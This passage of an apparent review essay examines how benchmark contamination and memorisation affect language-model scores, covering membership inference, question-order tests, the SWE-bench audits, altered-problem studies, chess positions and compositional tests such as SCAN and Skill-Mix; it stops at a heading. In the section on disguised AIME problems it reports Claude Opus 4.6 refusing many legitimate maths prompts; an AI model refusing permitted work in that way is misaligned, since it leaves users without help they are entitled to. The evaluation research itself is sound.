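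Researchers usually grade these methods by *AUC*, the chance that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random unseen one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Min-K% averaged 0.72 on a collection of Wikipedia articles that Shi and colleagues compiled. However, the seen articles dated from before 2017 and the unseen ones from 2023 or later, so the method may have detected differences between old and new articles. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple programs could separate the seen and unseen texts in such collections without using the model. *FiMMIA* (2025) found similar flaws in most of the newer collections it examined.

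Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) made a fairer comparison in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They tested Min-K% and four other methods on Pythia models, using training and held-out texts from the same sources in the Pile. No method reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub code. On Wikipedia, Min-K% scored 0.517 for the largest model, barely better than guessing.

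Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. A large model is usually trained on each text only about once, among billions of others, so the text leaves little trace. "Unseen" texts also share a lot of wording with the training data. In the held-out Wikipedia articles, 32.5% of the 7-grams occurred somewhere in that data. Changing a few tokens in a training text was also enough to make it look unseen to the methods.

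More thorough methods either take a lot of compute or are still weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, explain that the strongest methods require training many comparison models. Examining a model's internal states has not helped much. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a probe that reached an AUC of only 0.54 for texts that occurred once in the training data.

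A benchmark has many questions, though, and weak evidence from each can add up. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that membership inference can work when it pools many documents. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest share of contaminated questions that a check would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

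smallest detectable share ≈ 2.49 / (e · √m)

Here m is the number of questions checked, and e is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations. With a gap of 0.2 and 1,000 questions, the smallest detectable share of seen questions is about 39%, so a benchmark with a third of its questions in the training data could easily pass. The formula is only a guide, because it proved unreliable in the paper's own experiments with few questions. The paper also cites a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 contamination checks gave the right result. A report of "no evidence of contamination" means little unless it states how much contamination the check could have found.

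### The order of the questions

Membership inference has no reliable false-alarm rate, because nobody knows exactly how a model would score a text it had not seen. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using the order of the questions. Benchmarks are often public files with the questions in arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the file should not, on average, give the published order a higher probability than a random one, but a model trained on the file may do so because it has memorised which question follows which.

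The simplest version of the test compares the published order with random shuffles of the same questions:

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

If 4 of 99 shuffles are more probable than the published order, p is 5/100, or 0.05. If none is, p is 0.01, the smallest value that 99 shuffles can give. A smaller p would require many more shuffles, and the model has to process the whole benchmark for each one. Oren and colleagues also developed a faster version, which divides the benchmark into about 50 parts and checks whether the published order tends to be more probable than the average shuffle within each part.

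To try it out, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten test sets. The faster test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times, but none of the three that appeared once. In further experiments, detection became reliable at about four copies. They then applied the test to four public models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and found little sign of contamination on eight benchmarks. The lowest p-value, 0.001 for Mistral on a set of science questions, was borderline given the number of tests they ran.

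The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the order of the questions is arbitrary. MMLU, a collection of exam questions, has a separate file for each subject, and the test flagged 14 of these files in models that could not have seen them. This could happen if a file puts similar questions next to each other. The same problem may affect *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which used the test on multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in nearly every model it checked. The test also misses benchmarks that were split up, reordered or reworded in the training data.

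### With only the answers

When a commercial service returns only text and not probabilities, researchers can ask the model to recite test items or complete them from the first few words. Oren and colleagues describe two such methods from 2023, one of which used GPT-4 to judge how close each completion came to the original. If a model recites an unpredictable item, that is good evidence of contamination. But a model can benefit from a question it cannot recite, so failure to recite is poor evidence that the test was absent from training.

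Another approach is to reword a question and see whether the model does worse. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, measured how much this would miss. They trained four models on the published wording of 100 school mathematics problems. The models gained 25 points more on those problems than on comparable problems they had not been trained on. But the models also gained 19 points on rewordings they had never seen, so comparing the two wordings would have revealed only about 6 of the 25 points. The estimate of the hidden share is imprecise, ranging from 50% to 113%, but even at the low end the comparison would miss half the effect.

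### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The most prominent use of recitation concerned SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's code and a description of a fault or missing feature, and must change the code to pass hidden tests. Each problem has a *reference fix*, the change the project's programmers made. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports an audit of the benchmark and recommends that developers stop using it.

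OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the problem, the reference fix and the tests. It had up to 15 turns to elicit what the other model had memorised, and could change its approach after each reply. A separate model rated how much new information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI staff then reviewed the examples they published.

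All three models recalled details of reference fixes, but Gemini's published example is the most convincing. Given only a problem's identification number, Gemini produced the substance of the description and the corrected line of code, with the right line numbers. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact condition added by a fix that skips a database query when the username is missing. Its prompt had already described that behaviour, so a good programmer could have guessed much of the fix, though not that it also covered a missing password. Claude quoted a comment word for word, but the fix deleted that comment, so the comment was already in the project's public code and Claude may have memorised the project rather than the benchmark.

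The audit does not show how much of any model's score came from recall. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 problems each model could recall, or compare scores on recalled problems with scores on the rest. A model might also recall a fix that it could have worked out anyway. The nearest thing to a measurement is the 31 problems GPT-5.2 solved that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside knowledge. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the suggestion that this parameter had perhaps been added in a later version of the software. If all 31 solutions depended on such knowledge, they would account for about 6 percentage points of its score, but recall could also have helped with the other problems.

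The audit also examined the tests. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 problems that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, such as a function name that the description never gave. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed. The flawed problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is still more than earlier estimated. The research group Epoch AI had put the figure at 5–10%, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

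Bad tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, while contamination raises them. The two faults also interact, because a model that has memorised the project's later code may produce the unstated function name.

### How SWE-bench Pro has held up

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Its probing had found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. About five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

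The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passed every sound task and none of the broken ones would score about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lenient tests probably explain some of those passes. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent review of 100 random problems, found that the most common fault was tests that barely checked the required feature. OpenAI's reviewers also found such tests, but considered them the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks.

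Recall may explain some of the rest. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-bench Pro score, and that Anthropic reported similar signs for Claude Opus 4.7. In the notes Ganhotra quotes, neither developer says how much the scores would fall without the affected problems.

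Ganhotra also cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, in which models did far better on the coding problems that most resembled their training data than on those that least resembled it. This is suggestive, but common problems also tend to be easy. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate in the corpus. Such a gap would therefore appear even if the duplicates had no effect, so measuring their effect requires an experiment.

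### Training on half the test

Spiesberger and colleagues divided three benchmarks in half. They gave OLMo 3 further training on copies or semantic duplicates of one half, then tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether any improvement went beyond the original one. MuSR, for example, contains murder mysteries that a program generated from a list of facts and clues. Its semantic duplicates told a new story based on the same facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

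| Benchmark (related benchmark) | Before training | After exact copies: seen / unseen half | After semantic duplicates: seen / unseen half | Related benchmark: before / after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 85.8 / 86.2 | 28.3 / 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1 / 49.3 |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

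On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both seen and unseen mysteries, so the model cannot simply have memorised the answers. Training on texts that resembled the mysteries but were not duplicates made little difference. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern *shallow generalisation* because accuracy improved on new items from the same benchmark but not on a related benchmark.

The evidence that the gain was shallow is weaker than the evidence that it spread to other tests. OLMo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so that benchmark may have been too hard to show an improvement. ARC-Challenge's science questions have little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval is the best match of the three because it also consists of short Python problems, and its score rose by nearly 12 points. ZebraLogic is hard to interpret because OLMo 3 had already trained on about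 half of it.

The training examples also included step-by-step reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. When a weaker model wrote the reasoning for MuSR, the gain was about 4 or 5 points smaller. This suggests that OLMo 3 was partly learning how to work through a mystery, not just getting used to the format.

A second experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary post-training data at that rate and trained OLMo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on the mixture. After ten passes through the data, each model scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than the same model trained without duplicates.

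Calling the rate of duplicates "realistic" is generous, because it comes from simple Python exercises and the search found no duplicates of MuSR in OLMo 3's real training data. With four duplicates for each of 125 mysteries, one training example in 20 was a version of a MuSR mystery. OLMo 3 showed no gain on unseen mysteries after five passes, and about half of the gap that appeared later arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse. The two Qwen models gained sooner and more clearly. The experiment therefore shows that a modest number of duplicates can raise a score by 10 points, but not that duplicates have raised the published scores of commercial models by that much.

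### Cheating or learning?

If a model recites the answer to a test question it has seen, its score on that question does not measure its skill. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems had mostly this effect, raising accuracy by 17 points on the seen half and only 2 on the unseen half. The MuSR result is harder to classify. The model solved mysteries that were not in its additional training, which would normally be evidence of learning, but it had practised on problems from the same generator, so its score may overstate how well it would do on mysteries constructed differently.

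Some of this can reasonably be counted as legitimate skill. A pupil who practises a hundred price puzzles and then solves the one about the bat and ball has learned to solve price puzzles. Wray and Pegg took a similar view of exam candidates who memorise phrases for every likely topic. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the argument that developers could aim to include every common task in the training data, so that most users would rarely need a model to go beyond it. They reply that anyone reporting scores should then say so, and that a model that does well on familiar examples may still fail on unfamiliar ones.

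Whether the gain is legitimate depends on what someone claims from the score. A company that needs short Python functions can reasonably welcome the improvement on MBPP, especially since HumanEval scores improved too. Someone who claims that OLMo 3 became better at reasoning because it gained 20 points on MuSR would need evidence from other kinds of puzzle. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting each main benchmark alongside a related one on which the model already scores well above chance, a condition their own test of MuSR did not meet.

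## Do scores survive altered problems?

The base-eight version of the bat-and-ball puzzle is an *altered problem*, one that the original method still solves but that has a different answer from the remembered one. A model that solves the original but fails the altered version may have relied on memory. Researchers can therefore look for recall by altering problems and measuring how far the score falls, even if they can't see the training data.

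The meaning of a drop in score depends on which part of the problem changed. If only the names and numbers are new, a remembered answer is useless but a remembered template still works. A new rule can make the template fail too. Other tests disguise the material. LINGOLY-TOO, for example, disguises the writing systems of the real languages in its puzzles, so a model that knows a language gets little help from that knowledge.

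### Adding in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks and called the new versions *counterfactual tasks*. For example, they swapped the knights and bishops at the start of a chess game and invented a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero.

Their simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in base nine, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and writes nine as "10". In 27 + 62, the right-hand column is 7 + 2, which makes nine, giving 0 and a carried 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which also makes nine, so the answer is 100. The familiar base-ten answer, 89, is not a valid number in base nine because it contains the digit 9.

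A model could fail this task because it did not follow the instruction or had not learned what base nine is. Wu and colleagues checked for this by also asking for the next whole number in base nine, which is easier than adding. In base nine, 20 comes after 18, and a model still counting in base ten would answer 19. If a model passes this check but gets the sums wrong, it can count under the new rule but cannot reliably add with it.

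GPT-4 and three other models of the time consistently did worse on the counterfactual tasks, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. GPT-4 usually passed the checks, so misunderstanding does not explain most of its drop. Giving it up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap on addition problems but did not close it.

The models still beat chance on most of the changed tasks, and the models that did better on the original tasks usually did better on the changed ones too. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model may use some reasoning and some reciting.

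### A score for memorisation

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) based a score on the drop. It used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight who had said something false. Bob must therefore be a knave, which makes Ann's statement true and Ann a knight. If Ann instead says "Bob and I are the same kind", the only solution is that both are knights. The changed statement gives a different answer, but the puzzle can be solved by the same method.

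Their *memorisation score* is:

accuracy × (1 − consistency under alteration)

Consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a change. The score is accuracy multiplied by one minus consistency. If a model solves 80 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60% of those 80 after a change, its score is 0.80 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.32, because it solved 32 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form.

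The score needs a comparison because a model that remembers nothing can still solve a puzzle and then fail an altered version of it. If such a model had an 80% chance of solving any puzzle in any form, it would score 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. Xie and colleagues therefore compared scores on puzzles from the training data with scores on unseen ones.

Researchers gave Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o mini further training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, using up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two people to eight. Scores were generally higher on the training puzzles than on unseen ones, and reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. Changing a statement in a puzzle lowered scores more than rewording the puzzle did. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models solved almost none of the puzzles.

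Even so, the models became better at puzzles they had not seen. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no explanations, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of the unseen ones, compared with almost none before.

The score can also rise while a model becomes more consistent. If accuracy goes from 40% to 90% and consistency from 40% to 60%, the score rises from 0.24 to 0.36. A high score is therefore evidence that a model has memorised some answers, but it does not show that the model cannot reason.

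### School mathematics with new numbers

GSM8K is a public set of about 8,500 school maths problems that developers have often used to compare models. In 2024, two groups of researchers made new problems to check whether models had memorised the old ones. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* introduced GSM1k, a set of newly written problems in the same style. Mirzadeh and colleagues made GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filling each with 50 combinations of names and numbers. They reported that scores dropped consistently across 25 models and took this as a sign of limited logical reasoning.

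In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 of these models. They suspected that many of the drops were noise because there were only 100 original questions.

A drop in score on altered problems can be due to chance, especially when the test has few questions. As a simplified example, suppose a model answers 100 questions and one altered version of each. It gets ten questions right only in their original form and five right only in their altered form, so its score drops by five points. If alteration had no effect, so that each of these 15 changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 30% of the time. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions, it would occur less than once in 10,000 times.

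Długosz and colleagues used a statistical model that let each question have its own difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 language models showed a statistically significant change. For five of those eight, the effect disappeared with each of four other ways of writing the prompt.

The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

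γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

A question with the numbers 5, 20 and 300 scores 0.7 + 1.3 + 2.5 = 4.5, the sum of their base-10 logarithms. Allowing for the difference in these scores removed the statistical significance in half of the remaining cases, so some of the models may have had trouble with the arithmetic rather than the reasoning.

A drop can be real without being statistically significant. However, consistent drops across 25 models could still be due to chance, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, for example because they used smaller numbers, all the models' scores would tend to drop together.

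Newer models still lose some accuracy on these tests. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) found a drop on GSM-Symbolic in every model it tested. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tested 14 model configurations, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5, and found measurable drops on GSM-Symbolic and similar sets. The largest drops came from combining changes of meaning with the other alterations.

Large drops in score have become less common, however. Earlier studies reported drops of over 30% from reordering the facts in a problem and up to 65% from adding a single clause. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the 100 problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. The stronger models handled most changes of wording and format, and adding distracting material caused only GPT-4o mini's score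 to collapse.

### Harder problems in disguise

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) took problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, and disguised their text in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word, writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid or alternating its words with those of another problem. The prompt included instructions for undoing the disguise.

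GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still performed well on the disguised prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only leading model that did not, because it refused to answer many of them. Refusals counted as wrong answers, although a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem. The worst of the five open-weight models lost 54% on average. Some of that loss may also be due to a length limit, since answers longer than about 32,000 tokens counted as failures.

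This is a weaker test of memory than base-nine addition because the disguise leaves the answer unchanged. The problems come from the public 2024 and 2025 competitions, so a model that decodes the text could recall a published solution. The results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that these models do not depend much on how a problem usually looks, but do not rule out recall.

### Does the old answer come back?

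When a model gives the original answer to an altered problem, that is more specific evidence of recall than a drop in score, which does not show why the model failed.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested for memorisation using 250 school maths problems, written in English and translated into ten other languages. They tested three models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each model, they selected the problems it solved at least once in ten attempts without writing out any reasoning. They then made two versions of each problem, a paraphrase with the same answer and a version with one number changed, which was meant to change the answer. A model that calculates should get the paraphrase right and stop giving the old answer when the number changes.

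For the 32-billion-parameter model, the results in English and Swahili were:

| | English, no written reasoning | English, with reasoning | Swahili, no written reasoning | Swahili, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: correct | 81% | 99% | 83% | 92% |
| Changed number: old answer | 32% | 20% | 37% | 22% |

Written reasoning helped on both versions. The 20% and 22% are upper limits on recall, because about 10% of the edits did not change the answer and each model had ten attempts, which gave it more chances to produce the old number by mistake. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models partly memorise but mostly recalculate, which seems a fair reading for the larger models. The smallest model did much worse in Swahili, where it answered only 45% of the paraphrases correctly without reasoning and 35% with it.

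In *MemoReason* (2026), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues looked for the same effect in longer texts. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each document, with invented people and places and new dates and numbers. Rules kept the facts consistent, so if an article reported 14 casualties, with nine injured and five dead, the new figures also had to add up.

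All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious documents when a question needed reasoning and its answer had changed. Over all the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest accuracy in both settings, but it fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. Tighidet and colleagues tested the effect of more reasoning only on GPT-OSS-20B, where it did not remove the gap.

When the models got reasoning questions wrong in the fictitious versions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of their answers matched the real-world fact. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps models, but not usually by letting them skip the reasoning and repeat a stored answer.

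That conclusion is stronger for the fictitious documents than for the real ones. A model might use a remembered fact when it agrees with the document and drop it when the two conflict. Such a model would rarely give the old answer, but memory would still raise its score on the real documents.

The drop also may not be mainly due to reasoning. Some questions only required the model to find a fact stated in the document, and all nine models did worse on these too when the answer had changed. GPT-OSS-20B dropped 7.0 points on both kinds of question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped 7.8 points on reasoning but only 3.1 on finding facts, and the second drop was not statistically significant. For some models, then, the difficulty may be handling unfamiliar names and numbers.

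### Chess without familiar positions

Chess lets researchers vary by degrees how familiar a problem is. For *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) made three sets of 500 positions. Each position in the first set had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. They made the second set by playing ten random moves for each side and discarding any position found in the database. For the third, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random. They couldn't check the models' training data, but it almost certainly included many positions from the first set and few, if any, from the third.

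The table shows how often two models proposed an illegal move at their lowest reasoning settings.

| Model | Well-known position | After random moves | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Good moves may be harder to find in a strange position, but the rules are the same. Pleiss and colleagues therefore regard the illegal moves as their best evidence that models fail to apply the rules outside familiar positions.

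But the sets also differ in how easy it is to make an illegal move. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random placements, compared with 0.4% of the well-known positions. A player in check must get out of it on that move, so many otherwise legal moves are illegal. Positions in check accounted for 57% to 97% of each model's illegal moves in the third set. Among positions without check, illegal moves were still more common in the third set than in the second, but by a smaller margin.

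An output limit also affected Claude's figure, cutting off 40% of its answers in the third set. Those without a legal move counted as illegal. Leaving out all the cut-off answers reduces its illegal-move rate to 54.3%.

GPT-5 proposed illegal moves in at least 70% of the random placements with minimal reasoning, but in little more than 10% with moderate reasoning. Pleiss and colleagues nevertheless suggest that reasoning mainly amplifies memory, partly because the *ratio* of the models' losses in unfamiliar positions to those in familiar ones grew with reasoning.

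They measured the loss from each move in hundredths of a pawn, counting an illegal move as 1,000. I calculated from their percentages that, with reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell from about 846 to 299 in the random placements and from about 51 to 12 in the well-known positions. The ratio between the two losses rose from 16 to 25, but the difference shrank from about 795 to 287. Whether reasoning widened the gap therefore depends on the measure used, so this is weak evidence that reasoning mostly helps memory.

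### Harder or less familiar?

The usual objection to these studies is that the altered problems are harder. Wu and colleagues accept that this is sometimes true. For example, to find a note in a melody that has been moved to another key, a musician may first recall it in the usual key and then take the extra step of converting it.

Their results for addition are harder to explain this way. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11. If distance from base ten made a sum harder, the opposite should have happened. The result suggests that familiarity had a separate effect, although it does not show how much of the total drop familiarity caused.

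People also do worse with unfamiliar material. They read common phrases faster than new ones, but they can still understand new sentences. Wu and colleagues reply that people given enough time can usually adapt to a new rule, even if they make mistakes when hurried. They did not test this, and they admit that their models may also have had too little opportunity to work through the problems.

The chess study has no human results for its positions. Pleiss and colleagues instead cite a 2023 experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which novices and experts looked for a double check, an attack on the king by two pieces at once. Replacing the usual chess symbols with letters slowed both groups down, but their error rates stayed below 1%. This supports the idea that people slow down before they start breaking rules, but the task was much simpler than choosing a legal move on a random board.

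These objections do not make altered problems useless, but they do mean that a convincing study needs several controls:

- It should compare each question with its own altered versions, and use enough questions to detect the size of drop it reports.
- The altered questions should be equally difficult in other respects, such as the size of the numbers or how often the king is in check.
- There should be a harmless change, such as a paraphrase, to show how much the score varies anyway.
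- If the rule changes, an easier question should check that the model has understood it.
- Refusals, answers cut off by a limit and repetitions of the old answer should appear separately from other errors.
- Models should have enough room to reason, since a result from the lowest setting may not apply to normal use.

The best control for difficulty would be a group of people, or a model, known not to have seen either version of the problems. If the control's accuracy falls by 5 points and the tested model's by 15, familiarity could account for about 10 points of the model's drop. This would work only if the control and the tested model had similar scores on the original problems, because a very weak solver's score can't fall far.

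A model that keeps its score on altered problems may still have used a familiar method. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that has seen three school maths problems with one that has seen 10,000. Solving a fourth problem may take real reasoning, while solving the 10,001st may be closer to "muscle memory". Changing the names and numbers would not distinguish the two models, because both would have to calculate a new answer. A test that distinguishes them needs problems that combine skills in ways the training data did not.

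## Can models combine known parts in new ways?

Someone who learns an invented verb, "dax", can immediately understand "dax twice" and "sing and dax". To test a network for the same ability, experimenters can train it from scratch on examples that include every part of a test item but not the combination, so that it cannot answer correctly from memory.

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without systematicity*, used this design in SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The network must translate each command into a sequence of actions, so that "jump twice and run" becomes JUMP JUMP RUN. In one test, "jump" appeared in the training set only on its own, while other verbs appeared in many combinations, such as "run twice" and "walk and look". The test commands included "jump twice" and "walk and jump".

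When Lake and Baroni divided the commands between training and testing at random, their best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. The best score fell to 1.2% when the combinations with "jump" were new, and to 20.8% when the test commands needed longer action sequences than any in training. They tested recurrent networks, an older type that reads words one at a time. Transformers, the type behind today's language models, did no better at first, scoring 0% on the length test in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019).

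A high score on SCAN would not have been strong evidence of novel composition either. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) reversed the task, so networks had to work out the command from the actions. Networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed task.

### Five tests

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) thought that researchers disagreed about networks partly because they meant different things by "compositional". They separated five properties and tested each one with an artificial language of instructions for editing strings of letters. For example, in "append swap F G H , repeat I J", "swap" exchanges the first and last letters of F G H to give H G F, and "repeat" turns I J into I J I J. "Append" then joins the results to make H G F I J I J.

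| Test | Question | Transformer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Can it handle pairs of functions, such as "swap repeat", that never occurred together in training? | 72% |
| Productivity | Can it handle longer instructions than those in training? | 50% |
| Substitutivity | Does its output stay the same when a synonym replaces a word? | 98%, or 90% if one of the two words occurred only in very short instructions |
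| Localism | Does it give the same output when it has to work out each part separately first? | 54% |
| Overgeneralisation | While learning exceptions, does it apply the general rule to them, like a child who says "goed"? | 88% |

The substitutivity and localism scores measure consistency, and the others measure accuracy. A high overgeneralisation score counts in the model's favour, because a model that applies a rule even where its training data contradict that rule has presumably learned it.

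On ordinary test items the transformer scored 92%, ahead of the two older types of network. Its score fell by 20 points when particular pairs of functions were new to it. This surprised Hupkes and colleagues, because the ordinary items also combined functions and letters in new ways. The model had probably learned some common pairs as single units. Its localism score also suggests that it often did not work from the innermost part outwards, as one would in arithmetic.

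### Why the design stopped working

Five years after SCAN appeared, a version of GPT-3 solved its length test almost perfectly with no special training. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) report the result in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*. With ordinary examples in the prompt, the model got 16.7% right, and examples with explanations did not help. Zhou and colleagues then had the model first break each command into smaller ones. "Look around right thrice and walk" became "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". The model translated these in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt, and accuracy rose to 99.7%.

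This took 8 examples of breaking up a command and 14 of translating one, whereas earlier specialised systems had trained on over 15,000. The few remaining errors were mostly mistakes in combining the parts. In one, the model had to repeat a four-part sequence three times but wrote nine parts instead of twelve.

The model was only partly responsible for this result. Zhou and colleagues chose the examples to cover the meaning of every kind of command and supplied the plan for dividing the commands. But the model did carry out combinations that were not in the prompt, and its poor score with ordinary examples suggests that it had not simply memorised SCAN from the web.

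However, nobody can ensure that "jump twice" is new to a model trained on much of the web. For this reason, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, consider SCAN and similar tests a poor fit for such models. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, suggest that the strongest claims may have to be limited to models that researchers have trained themselves. Researchers can get around the problem by asking for combinations so rare that the training text is unlikely to contain them, or by inventing the parts.

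### Too many combinations to have seen

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, tried the first approach. They listed 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. They then picked k skills and a topic at random and had a model write a text of at most k − 1 sentences that showed all the skills. When the topic was duelling and the skills included metaphor and everyday physics, GPT-4 wrote of a victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground".

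The number of ways to choose 5 skills from 100 is:

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520

This sounds like more than any training text could cover, but a large corpus may contain 50 billion sentences, or over 600 for each set of skills. The number of sets therefore proves little without an estimate of how rare each one is. Yu and colleagues estimated the average number of times a given combination of k skills and a topic occurs in the corpus as at most:

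pₛᵏ × pₜ × L

Here pₛ is the average share of short passages that show a given skill (at most 1.44%), pₜ is the average share on a given topic (at most 0.22%), and L is the number of sentences. For five skills without a topic, the result is about 31, so a typical set could already have occurred dozens of times. Adding the topic reduces this to 0.07, so at most about 7% of the combinations would occur.

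In the strictest version of the test, which excluded common skills and gave no credit for naming a skill in the text, GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of the five-skill combinations. Even if it had succeeded on every combination in the corpus, these would account for 7 of the 12 percentage points, so about 40% of its successes would still be new. With six skills, it got full marks on 8% of the combinations. At most 0.1% of all six-skill combinations would occur in the corpus, so nearly all its successes would be new.

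The calculation assumes that the skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. A passage with one rhetorical trick may well contain others. They also used a public corpus as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, and measured how common the skills were in three-sentence passages, although an answer with five skills could have four sentences. The argument for five skills would fail if the combinations were twice as common as estimated, while the argument for six would fail only if they were about 80 times as common.

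The scoring is another weakness, because GPT-4 graded its own answers and only the best of three attempts counted. Yu and colleagues checked samples of the grades and found that human graders also disagreed a good deal.

A model can also combine skills in a new way without connecting them closely. Yu and colleagues give an example of a partly successful answer, modelled on GPT-4's output. The answer was supposed to contain a metaphor, a red herring and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". It compares sewing to music, then turns to a question about birdsong with the words "but speaking of symphonies". That counts as a red herring, but a change of subject can follow almost any sentence, as can the generic phrases that exam candidates memorise. The answer leaves out the argument, which would have been the hardest part to fit in.

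### Practice at combining

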